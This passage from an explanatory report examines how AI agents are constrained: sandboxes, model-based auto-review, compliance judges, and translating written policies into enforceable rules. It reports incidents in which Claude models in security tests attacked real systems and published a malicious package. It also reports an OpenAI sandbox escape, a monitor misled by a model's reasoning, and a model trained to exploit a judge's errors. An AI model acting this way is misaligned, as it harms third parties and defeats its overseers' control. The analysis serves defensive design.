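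The sandboxes have gaps that a user might not expect. Claude Code's built-in tools for files and web pages run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead, so a limit on shell commands does not automatically apply to them. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it outside. A permission rule that allows the command's text also approves this retry, so a rule that checks only text can remove the sandbox's stronger limits on what the command does. Anyone relying on the sandbox for protection should use the settings that disable these retries and make Claude Code refuse to start without a sandbox.

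Codex always prompts for approval when a connected tool's makers have labelled a call as destructive. This protection depends on their labelling calls correctly.

### When a model guards the boundary

A strict sandbox blocks some legitimate work, such as downloading a library, so both companies let agents ask for exceptions. A person or a second language model can answer these requests. OpenAI calls its model-based version Auto-review and describes it in *Auto-review* as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

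*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for the use of auto-review inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer model had to judge only the other 720, which would have crossed the sandbox's boundary. It approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

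Claude Code's auto mode gives a model a larger role. Fixed rules allow the agent to read files and to edit those inside the project, where the user can usually undo changes. The model reviews most other actions, including shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. The table combines figures from Trębacz and colleagues and from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

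| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Invented cases of an agent going beyond its instructions | 9.7% | |
| Codex | Invented attacks with planted instructions | 0.7% | |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of an agent going beyond its instructions | 17% | |
| Claude Code | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
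| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls | | 0.4% |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not show which product is safer. Both reviewers did worse when the agent was overeager than when someone was trying to steal data. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

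Auto mode did much worse in an outside test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich gave Claude Code jobs such as cleaning up files and restarting services, with some instructions more specific than others. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8% of those it should have allowed. Some of the misses may have been edits inside the project, which the model never reviews.

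Human approval is not a reliable alternative for routine requests. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, although the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects.

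Trębacz and colleagues do not expect reviewers of this kind to give firm guarantees. Willison prefers fixed limits on files and network connections for the same reason. A model's judgement is more useful for deciding requests that these limits cannot settle than for replacing the limits.

### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. None of the prompts said which systems the model could attack, so only a network barrier would have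 kept the attack inside the exercise.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

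Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such reasoning as the explanation and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. A more accurate prompt might have prevented some of the harm, but probably not all of it.

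A working network barrier would have stopped the attacks whatever the models believed, and Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened with one in place. People relied on a description that did not match the installation, as they did with the wiring faults at Clapham and Waterloo. One remedy is to test the barrier from inside before each run by confirming that an attempt to reach an outside address fails. Claude Code's documentation recommends a similar check, asking the agent to write a file outside the sandbox.

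Existing barriers can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a separate case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. A network barrier could not have helped there without removing the access the testers wanted.

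Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two of them. A newer monitor that reads the models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated and its arguments led the monitor to the same conclusion. This supports the choice to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewer.

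### Harm through permitted channels

Limits on effects cannot prevent harm that uses only permitted files, destinations and credentials. OpenAI says its own policy for Codex allows expected network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But an expected destination can still receive the wrong data. An agent could upload code that belongs in a company's private project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to a public project there. By default, Claude Code's sandbox checks only the name of the site and does not read encrypted traffic, so it treats this upload the same as one to the private project.

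A more detailed rule can sometimes separate the two cases. Auto mode now checks whether the project receiving an upload is public, private or trusted. This check would stop the public upload but not an upload of a customer's passwords to a private project where too many colleagues can read them.

Permission to install software has a similar problem. Willison points out that auto mode's default rules let an agent install the packages a project lists, and one of those packages may contain malicious code. A sandbox limits what that code can reach, but the code can still damage anything in the project folder. Auto-review would not catch this, because it does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox.

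Even the backup is not completely safe, because an agent can cause the loss of correct records without deleting anything. Suppose the office agent has permission to edit the accounts and enters a month of invoices under the wrong customers. The nightly backup copies the errors. If the provider keeps each backup for only 30 days and nobody notices the mistake in that time, the provider will delete the last correct copy.

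Or suppose the agent writes to the caterer and confirms dinner for 200 guests instead of 20. It uses the right email account, contacts an approved address, opens no forbidden file and spends no money, so the harm comes entirely from what the message says.

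## Can a constraint refer to what the agent's words mean?

A supervisor can block an email that orders dinner for 200 guests instead of 20 only if it has a constraint on what the text means. Some such constraints only require comparing a number with a record. Others depend on words such as "misleading" or "confidential", which people do not always apply the same way.

### Four harmful emails

Suppose the office agent sends the caterer one of these emails:

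| Harm | Text of the email | Why it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| False promise | "We will pay the full bill by Friday." | The user has not agreed to pay by Friday |
| Disclosure | "Mr Hale is just out of hospital and can't have salt." | Mr Hale told the user this in confidence |
| Defamation | "Hill Florists took our deposit and never delivered." | The florist delivered on time |
| Bad advice | "Almond milk is fine for the guest with the nut allergy." | The guest could become seriously ill |

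In each case the supervisor sees send_email(caterer, body), the same call it sees when the agent asks about the menu. The harm depends on facts outside the call, such as what the user agreed to and what the florist did. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) use "policy-invisible violations" to mean actions that look valid and have the user's approval but break a policy because of facts hidden from the agent.

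Some of these harms have already happened. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) mentions a report of a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected a proposed change. Bad advice was common among the R-Judge records, where rules about the order of calls did poorly.

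### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have long studied rules that depend on ordinary words. H. L. A. Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) lists bicycles, roller skates and baby strollers as harder cases, because they seem to fit the definition of a vehicle but excluding them seems unreasonable. Hart wrote that a legal rule has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt", and called this feature of language open texture. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that Hart thought judges needed some discretion because nobody can specify in advance what to do in every future case.

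Lon Fuller replied in 1958 that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. Suppose residents want to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the council probably did not mean to exclude it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger who dozes off upright while waiting for a late train breaks this rule, and someone who has spread out a blanket for the night but is still awake does not, though most people would rather fine the second person.

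A machine-checked predicate misleading(email) has to return true or false for every email. "We paid you yesterday" is clearly misleading if there was no payment. It is less clear whether "We expect to pay this week" is misleading if the user has not decided when to pay. The predicate still returns an answer, which settles a question the rule's author never considered. Fuller's point also applies if the user is planning a surprise party and has the agent tell the guest of honour that the room is booked for a budget meeting. The email is deliberately misleading, but the rule's author probably didn't want to stop it.

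More careful drafting helps only up to a point. Legislators often choose words such as "reasonable" and "fair" so that courts can decide case by case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that no one can break such terms down into well-defined factors. A supervisor could return a third answer, "unsettled", and ask the user, but it would have to recognise which cases are unsettled.

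### Restricting the act of sending

A constraint can avoid questions of meaning by restricting who receives an email, which template it uses and when the agent sends it. A supervisor can enforce all three restrictions exactly.

A list of approved recipients stops the agent from emailing strangers about Mr Hale's health. But it would not stop any of the four emails above, because the caterer is on the list.

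A template is much stricter. Suppose the agent can send only "Thank you for invoice {number}. We will reply by {date}." It chooses just the number and the date, so it can't send any of the four emails, although it can still promise a reply that never comes. It also can't ask about the menu or negotiate the price. Templates suit receipts and reminders, but they remove most of the reason for having a language model write the emails. They also work only if each gap accepts a narrow type of value, because a gap for "comments" would let all four emails through.

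A time-based rule might delay every email by ten minutes so that the user can cancel it. The delay does little harm because few people expect an instant reply, but it helps only if the user reads the emails. A daily limit on emails would not prevent a defamatory claim, but it would reduce how many people receive it.

### Matching promises and figures to records

A supervisor can instead let the agent write freely but require every figure and commitment to match a record. If the booking lists 20 guests, the supervisor can block an email that orders dinner for 200. Comparing the two numbers is easy, but finding the figure in the email may not be, since the agent could write "ten tables of twenty" instead of "200".

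*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker of this sort for promises. A chatbot that has no scheduler and runs only when the user writes can't keep the promise "I will remind you tomorrow", and the checker can detect this as soon as the chatbot makes it. A language model first extracts each promise, including who must act and when. Fixed rules then compare the promise with the agent's tools. A promise fails if no tool can perform the action, if the agent will not be running at the time, or if it depends on a person the agent cannot assign work to. If a suitable tool exists, the agent must have called it in the same turn. The checker doesn't compare the details, so a reminder set for the wrong day passes.

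When four small open models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of their responses contained an empty promise or a false claim to have acted. The rate was 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, although it also judged the responses. Telling the small models the facts about their situation nearly halved their failures when no tool could help, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Running the checker on every reply and rewriting the ones it flagged removed more failures than firm written instructions did, and caused fewer needless refusals. Measured against human labels, the checker's errors were mostly false alarms.

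The bank's records are also useful for checking an agent's report that it has finished a task, because the check does not depend on the agent's tone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language models often miss false reports of this kind because they treat confident closing words as evidence of success.

Of the four emails to the caterer, this method can catch the promise to pay by Friday if the supervisor can look up approved payments, and the claim about the florist if the office keeps delivery records that the supervisor can check. It would probably miss the email about almond milk and allergies, because the office probably has no record of that. It would allow the disclosure about Mr Hale because the disclosure is true. Wu and Gong's supervisor checks each action against a graph of the organisation's data, and can allow the action, block it or ask for clarification.

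### GuardAgent and ShieldAgent

A second language model can judge an email without a template or a matching record. Two systems are designed to make such judgements more dependable by having ordinary software do part of the work.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model reads the written rules along with the agent's inputs and outputs, plans a check, and writes a short program to carry it out, using a list of available functions. The program's output is the verdict. One set of tests covered which hospital databases a doctor, nurse or administrator may use. In one case, answering a nurse's question required a diagnosis database that nurses could not access. A model that judged the request directly added the database to the nurse's list of permitted databases and allowed the request. GuardAgent's program compared the databases the question required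 with those the nurse could access, and refused it.

The other tests used six rules for web agents, with 100 forbidden tasks and 100 permitted ones. With GPT-4, GuardAgent missed 20 forbidden tasks and blocked no permitted ones. When GPT-4 judged the tasks directly, it missed 35. With a newer open model, Llama 3.3, GuardAgent missed 6 and wrongly blocked 8. GPT-4 did worst on a rule that let only users in certain countries search for films, music or videos. A program can easily compare countries, but the model first has to recognise that this broad rule applies to the task. It failed to do so when the request contained a lot of other detail.

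Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, start with rules in temporal logic, which a model extracts from policy documents. Each rule is built from predicates, such as "the user has confirmed". Before an action, models and other tools decide whether each relevant predicate is true, and software then checks the formulas. The system does not automatically block an action that breaks a rule. It gives each rule r a weight θ_r, learned from examples, and assigns each possible outcome μ the probability

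P(μ) = (1/Z) exp(Σ_r θ_r · [μ satisfies r])

The bracket is 1 if μ satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent allows the action if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where the user chooses ε. Suppose a rule to answer complaints on the day they arrive has weight 2, and a rule against giving payment dates has weight 0.5. A prompt reply that gives a payment date satisfies only the rule about complaints, and sending nothing satisfies only the rule about dates. The probabilities are 0.82 for sending and 0.18 for not sending, so with ε = 0 the reply goes out even though it breaks a rule.

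Chen and colleagues weight the rules because some extracted rules may be wrong, and treating every rule as absolute could cause many false blocks. In their tests, ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs and identified 90.1% of the broken rules. When GPT-4o read the whole policy and judged directly, it identified only 31.5%. When asked about each rule separately, it identified around 70% but wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of safe runs.

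### How often models misjudge compliance

More recent tests cover a wider range of rules. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had models judge customer-service conversations against written guidelines. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked a model's judgements about disclosures. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with people on four rules for a flight-booking agent, such as getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Beno tested 22 "decision models" on invented actions by coding agents. These models return a probability for each question without writing any text.

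| Judge | Violations missed | Compliant cases judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, customer-service guidelines (Yang and colleagues) | 16–22% | 7–8% |
| A model judging confidentiality (*Remembering More, Risking More*) | 1 of 62 | 95 of 793 |
| A model judging four booking rules (Mishra and colleagues) | 4 of 207 cases | 121 of 207 cases |
| Jev 1.14, with one-sentence rules (Beno) | 10.7% | 30.6% of harmless actions |
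| Jev 1.14, with examples added (Beno) | 1.8% | 4.8% of harmless actions |

These tests differ too much to rank the judges. Yang and colleagues chose violations that had already fooled a judging model, which raises the miss rate. They also marked GPT-5 wrong on a compliant turn if it applied the wrong guideline, even if it correctly found no violation. But the mistakes they describe would matter to any supervisor. GPT-5 demanded exact wording where a guideline allowed paraphrase, and it accepted behaviour that only resembled what a guideline required, such as continuing a conversation instead of transferring the customer to a person.

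Open texture explains only some errors. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, found that the best models judged web agents' compliance with about 90% accuracy. When people relabelled a sample, they agreed with the benchmark's own labels only 89.8% of the time, mostly because some policies or records were ambiguous, so even a very good judge could hardly score much higher. By contrast, the two people in Mishra and colleagues' study almost always agreed with each other, so those rules had a settled meaning and the model misapplied them.

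Every violation of the explicit confirmation rule that the judge model flagged was a false alarm. Mishra and colleagues later replaced the judge with fixed checks. They had also been training another model to provoke violations, and during training the number of missing confirmations the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302. The fixed check confirmed none of them, so the trained model had learned to trigger the judge's mistakes. An agent trained against a judge might similarly learn to commit violations that the judge misses.

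Beno's results are more encouraging, although Beno works for a company developing such a supervisor. With one-sentence rules, Jev 1.14 raised a false alarm in only 2.49% of the cases where a rule did not apply. But the supervisor checked every action against 23 rules, so it interrupted almost a third of the harmless ones. Examples and counterexamples made the boundaries of each rule clearer. For a rule about permanently deleting data, moving a file to the trash is a useful counterexample. Strong models did nearly as well when Beno replaced specific command names with general descriptions, so they were not just matching words. In new scenarios, Jev missed 4.4% of the hazards and interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions.

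Precedents serve a similar purpose in law. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Hart and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both held that rules get their meaning from how people interpret them in different contexts. New examples can settle more borderline cases, but only after someone has noticed each case and decided it.

### When one predicate is only probably right

FORGE, the supervisor that Palumbo and colleagues built, lets authors use a model's judgement as a predicate in an otherwise exact rule:

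```
Deny(x) :- ExternalEmail(x), Misleading(x)
```

The model may mislabel an email, so FORGE can guarantee only that it blocks every external email the model labels misleading. Even if the model misses few misleading emails, the misses add up as the agent sends more, especially since it can reuse wording that has already passed.

The way a rule combines its predicates also matters. Consider two versions of a rule for outgoing emails:

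```
allow if approved_recipient and judged_harmless
allow if approved_recipient or judged_harmless
```

If a rule allows an email only when the recipient is approved and the model judges the email acceptable, the model's errors can affect only which emails reach approved recipients. If the rule joins those conditions with "or" instead, one wrong judgement can send an email to a stranger. Letting a model approve exceptions to a sandbox works like the "or" rule. Using a model's judgement to narrow what exact rules allow is therefore safer than using it to widen what they allow.

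Even a fairly accurate judge can raise more false alarms than real ones. The confidentiality judge wrongly flagged 12% of compliant cases. If one email in a thousand disclosed confidential information, a supervisor with that error rate would stop about 120 harmless emails for every disclosure.

### Judging a disclosure by its context

Privacy researchers have turned part of a social norm into checkable rules. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a disclosure is proper if it fits the norms of the situation. The theory describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle (the condition for sharing it), as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) explains. The norms also depend on the purpose of the context. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which an agent may properly share to arrange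 a delivery but not to request product support.

In the email about Mr Hale, the subject is Mr Hale, the sender is the agent, the recipient is the caterer, the information is about health, and the transmission principle is confidence. If Mr Hale had asked the user to explain the situation to the caterer, the same email would be proper. The agent could also write "one meal without salt, please", which gives the caterer enough information without mentioning the hospital.

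In 2006, Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum expressed norms of this kind, taken from privacy legislation, in temporal logic. In the notation of the payment rule, a simplified norm for a shop's agent might be

□ ∀c ∀r: discloses(r, c, address) → courier(r) ∧ ◆ ordered_delivery(c)

In words, the agent may give customer c's address to recipient r only if r is a courier and c has already ordered a delivery. A supervisor can check both conditions against the shop's records. The logic does not determine whether the norm is good, because Barth and colleagues took the norms as given.

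Automatic enforcement also covered only some of the norms that the language could express. According to *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), the original work could enforce only norms in propositional logic, which cannot express "for every customer". Later researchers extended enforcement to parts of the richer logic.

Some current rules for agents have a similar form. One in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lets a customer-service agent tell customers their own booking details but not other customers' details or full credit card numbers. Software can check whether the details belong to the recipient and recognise the format of a card number.

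The hardest term to check is "discloses", because an email can reveal that Mr Hale has been ill without using any medical word. Designers could give the agent a separate tool, share_details(subject, type, recipient), and the supervisor could then apply the norm exactly to each call. But if the agent can also write about Mr Hale in an ordinary email, a person or a model must first judge whether the email reveals anything about his health.

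## Who writes the constraints, and how are errors and gaps found?

A supervisor that enforces its rules perfectly can still fail if the rules are bad. Signalling engineers refined their principles over generations by learning from accidents, but an office that adopts an agent needs rules before any accidents have happened. It can analyse what might go wrong and derive rules from that, translate its existing policies into enforceable rules, or have a language model draft new rules for each task.

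### From a loss to a rule

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to derive safety constraints. In Thomas's (2020) outline, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur.

Suppose the user fears paying for a party that will not take place. The loss is the wasted money, and the hazard is that a payment leaves the account for a cancelled booking. The user instructs the agent, the agent orders payments from the bank, and it learns about the world from the mailbox and the account history. Analysts then go through the agent's actions one by one. Thomas (2013) lists four ways in which an action can be hazardous:

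| Type of unsafe action | Example with send_money |
|---|---|
| A necessary action does not happen | The agent misses the deposit deadline and the caterer gives the date away |
| An unsafe action happens | The agent pays for a booking the user has cancelled |
| An action comes too early or too late | The agent pays before the caterer has confirmed the date |
| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | Monthly payments continue after the last event |

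Thomas notes that accidents often happen when a controller has an incorrect model of the process it controls. The agent might read the booking on Monday and pay on Wednesday, although the user cancelled on Tuesday. The constraint therefore has to refer to the state of the booking at the moment of payment. In the notation of the payment rule, with b for the booking, it is

□ ∀p ∀a ∀b: send_money(p, a, b) → (¬cancelled(b) S confirmed(b))

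In words, the agent may pay for a booking only if the caterer has confirmed it and nobody has cancelled it since.

The last step is to match each term with an event the supervisor can detect. The office agent's send_money has no argument for the booking, so its designers would have to add one. The supervisor can detect a cancellation sent by email, because it passes through the agent's tools, but not one made by phoning the caterer. If the user has to enter phone cancellations in a booking record, the supervisor actually enforces the rule "no payment after someone has recorded a cancellation".

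A simpler rule would block the payment whenever anything in the booking record had changed since the agent read it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a database whose contents changed just before an action took effect. When the change was harmless, a guard that looked only for a new version number blocked 80% of the actions, while a guard that checked the conditions for safety blocked none. Neither guard allowed an unsafe change in the situations it was designed for, so the only benefit from the extra work of writing the exact condition was fewer false blocks.

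In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. They list everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, and treat damage to anything these people value as a possible loss. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

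Doshi and colleagues require that notices contain only essential details, to protect the user's privacy. They turn this into a rule about data. Event details must be hidden from people who are not attending, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that must be hidden from its recipient. Another rule requires an email to each of the other attendees immediately after every update, because they need to know about changes.

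Doshi and colleagues recommend agents built for one task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent. The hazard analysis is also tedious, and engineers increasingly have language models draft it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such drafting tool and finds hazards in the tool itself. For example, someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool could email a report that still contains unresolved errors.

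### NOMOS and the translation of written policies

Many organisations already have written policies, which a language model can translate into rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measures how often these translations go wrong.

In NOMOS, people first write a fixed list of conditions and the code that evaluates each one. NOMOS then splits a policy into clauses, and a language model matches each clause with a condition from the list and the tools that the condition should govern. For example, the model turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the ticket is basic economy. The model makes five attempts, and NOMOS keeps the rules that appear in most of them. Ordinary software checks the rules and later enforces them without a language model.

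Yu and colleagues tried this on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service tests in τ-bench. Both the agent and the translator used a small open model.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five attempts | 79 | 53 |
| Candidates with a structural defect | 29 | 7 |
| Rules in the final set | 10 | 5 |
| Policy sections that produced a candidate | 6 of 8 | 8 of 12 |
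| Share of the agent's changes that broke a rule, without NOMOS | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| The same share with NOMOS | 2.6% | 6.9% |

Most of the candidates were dropped as duplicates, but the structural defects were more serious. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. In the airline set, a rule about confirming changes also covered eight tools that only look things up, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status.

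A stronger model does not remove the problem. When Yu and colleagues used a leading commercial model as the translator, it wrote a rule requiring authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could run, although the airline agent has no authentication tool. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

### Clauses that did not become rules

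Yu and colleagues report coverage by section, but a section that produced one rule may contain other clauses that produced none. To measure these gaps, they wrote reference rules by hand for 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses, then replayed recordings of the unsupervised agent. Of the calls that the reference rules refused, the translated rules also refused 97.4% for airline but only 80.5% for retail.

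Some of the missing clauses are easy to formalise. NOMOS had no rule about where a refund may go or about exchanging an item for the identical item. These two omissions account for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations, and Yu and colleagues wrote reference rules for both.

Other clauses are hard to translate into automatic checks. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer says yes. Software can look for the "yes", but Yu and colleagues found no mechanical way to check that the agent listed the details. NOMOS also cannot enforce clauses about what the agent may say, because it checks only tool calls.

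A clause can also have more than one reasonable translation. If the agent announces three changes and the customer says yes once, the policy doesn't make clear whether that covers all three. Yu and colleagues required a separate yes for each change and found a violation rate of 66.3% for the unsupervised airline agent. The rate is 36.8% if one yes covers the whole batch. Someone at the airline should choose between these readings, but a translator makes the choice without telling them.

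The rule about basic economy shows that a translation can also block actions the policy allows. The full policy lets basic economy customers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights. The same tool changes both flights and cabins, so the rule blocked upgrades too. The hand-written rule had the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it only after another model judged the refusals against the full policy.

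### Conseca writes a policy for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that fixed rules will always be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others, because whether an action is appropriate depends on what the user requested. For example, an agent may delete emails when asked for a clean-up, but not when asked for a summary. Their system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new policy for every request.

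The policy model receives the request, the tool documentation, and context the developers trust, such as the user's name and the list of email addresses. It never receives the contents of emails or files, so instructions planted there cannot influence the policy. The model writes a policy that lists the tools the agent may use, gives patterns the arguments must match, and explains each choice in English. Ordinary software then enforces the policy.

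Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented office tasks. They also planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security problems.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| No changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca completed about as many tasks as the loose fixed policy but allowed forwarding in only one, where the user had told the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested. Such a request gives the policy model very little information about which actions to allow, because that depends on emails it can't read. The test was small, with a single planted email.

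The obvious danger is that nobody checks the policy. One of Tsai and Bagdasarian's published examples contains a mistake. The user has asked for replies to urgent work emails. According to the English explanation, the recipient must be on the work email list, but the pattern accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including eve@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different organisation. The policy also requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, which would block a reply headed "Re: server down".

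A careful reader would catch both mistakes, but few users will read a page of patterns before every task. Conseca's developers can have experts review the policies afterwards, but that may be too late. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that Conseca's guarantees assume the policy generator is safe. It adds that a hijacked agent could predict the policy and reach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the related weakness that a policy allowing one email also allows a thousand.

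Yu and colleagues compared task-by-task rules with a general policy by running Progent, which also has a model write rules for each task, on the same AgentDojo banking tasks as NOMOS. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time with no defence, 5.6% with Progent and 0.0% with NOMOS. Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming an account, so rules derived from the request could not specify the right one. NOMOS's general policy allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the account history.

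The comparison somewhat favours NOMOS, because Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it after watching ordinary runs. But the comparison still suggests treating a task's policy like a model's judgement of an email, and using it only to narrow rules that people have reviewed.

### Rules that conflict or never fire

Rules that are each sensible on their own can be impossible to follow together. Doshi and colleagues mention, as one cautious option, forbidding all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But their other rule requires emails after every update, so an agent that has listed the events could never change the calendar without breaking a rule.

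Software can search for such conflicts. Doshi and colleagues modelled their agent in Alloy, a tool that examines every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without rules, Alloy quickly found that private data could reach an outside email address. With the rules, it found no violations, and the agent could still complete useful sequences, such as moving a meeting and telling the participants.

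NOMOS checks for deadlocks only within single rules. Yu and colleagues built a file of two rules, one of which blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other, and NOMOS loaded it without an error or warning.

A rule that never fires is harder to notice than one that blocks too much. For a set of office tasks, NOMOS produced a rule against emailing unknown people. The rule checked an argument called "recipient", but the email tool names it "recipients", so the software found no value to test and let every email through. On messaging tasks, all 15 successful attacks passed through a rule with a similar mismatch.

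Yu and colleagues added a check that compares the argument names and substitutes a broader condition that blocks any target the user has not named. This stopped all 15 attacks, but it also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary messaging tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. The mismatch had hidden how much legitimate work the policy would block.

### Broken rules, replays and line-by-line review

Testers can also deliberately break a correct rule to check that their tests detect the change. Zheng and colleagues removed one clause at a time from their database guard. The complete guard allowed no unsafe changes. Without the authorisation clause, 8.3% of a typical model's proposals led to an unsafe change. The figure was 6.8% without the clause on the state of the resource and 4.2% without the clause against repeating an action. Their tests could therefore detect the loss of any of these clauses.

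Many tests are much weaker. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier translator whose developers planted errors in correct access rules and found that their five tests caught only 9.2% of the errors. The newer paper has the language model fill in a small fixed template instead of writing the rules, and checks the result by translating it back into English. Planting errors in rules also tests only the clauses that someone has thought of. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their guard's conditions did not cover, the guard stopped none of them.

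NOMOS tests its rules by replaying them over recorded runs in which an unsupervised agent succeeded, and counting the calls the rules would have refused. This exposed a mistake in a telephone company's rules. The policy told the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

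A refusal in a replay may be correct, because an agent can complete a task and still break the policy along the way. One airline rule refused 5 of the 6 bookings in successful runs. Most refusals of this kind occurred because the agent had made several changes after a single yes. Yu and colleagues flag a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls, so they also didn't flag the mistake about cabin upgrades.

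A replay cannot reveal a missing rule, because a rule that doesn't exist cannot block any action. To find one, someone has to compare the policy with the rules line by line, as He, Desai and colleagues (2026) did for *SOTERIA*, a system that checks an agent's plans. Yu and colleagues used a language model to help audit their reference rules. The model checked 159 of the agent's changes against the clauses those rules covered, and its verdicts differed from theirs on 77. Of these, 43 were matters of interpretation, 30 were the model's mistakes, 3 exposed real gaps in the rules, and 1 remained unresolved. Closing the three gaps raised the measured violation rate for retail with NOMOS from 3.3% to 6.9%.

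### Forty thousand dollars to the wrong people

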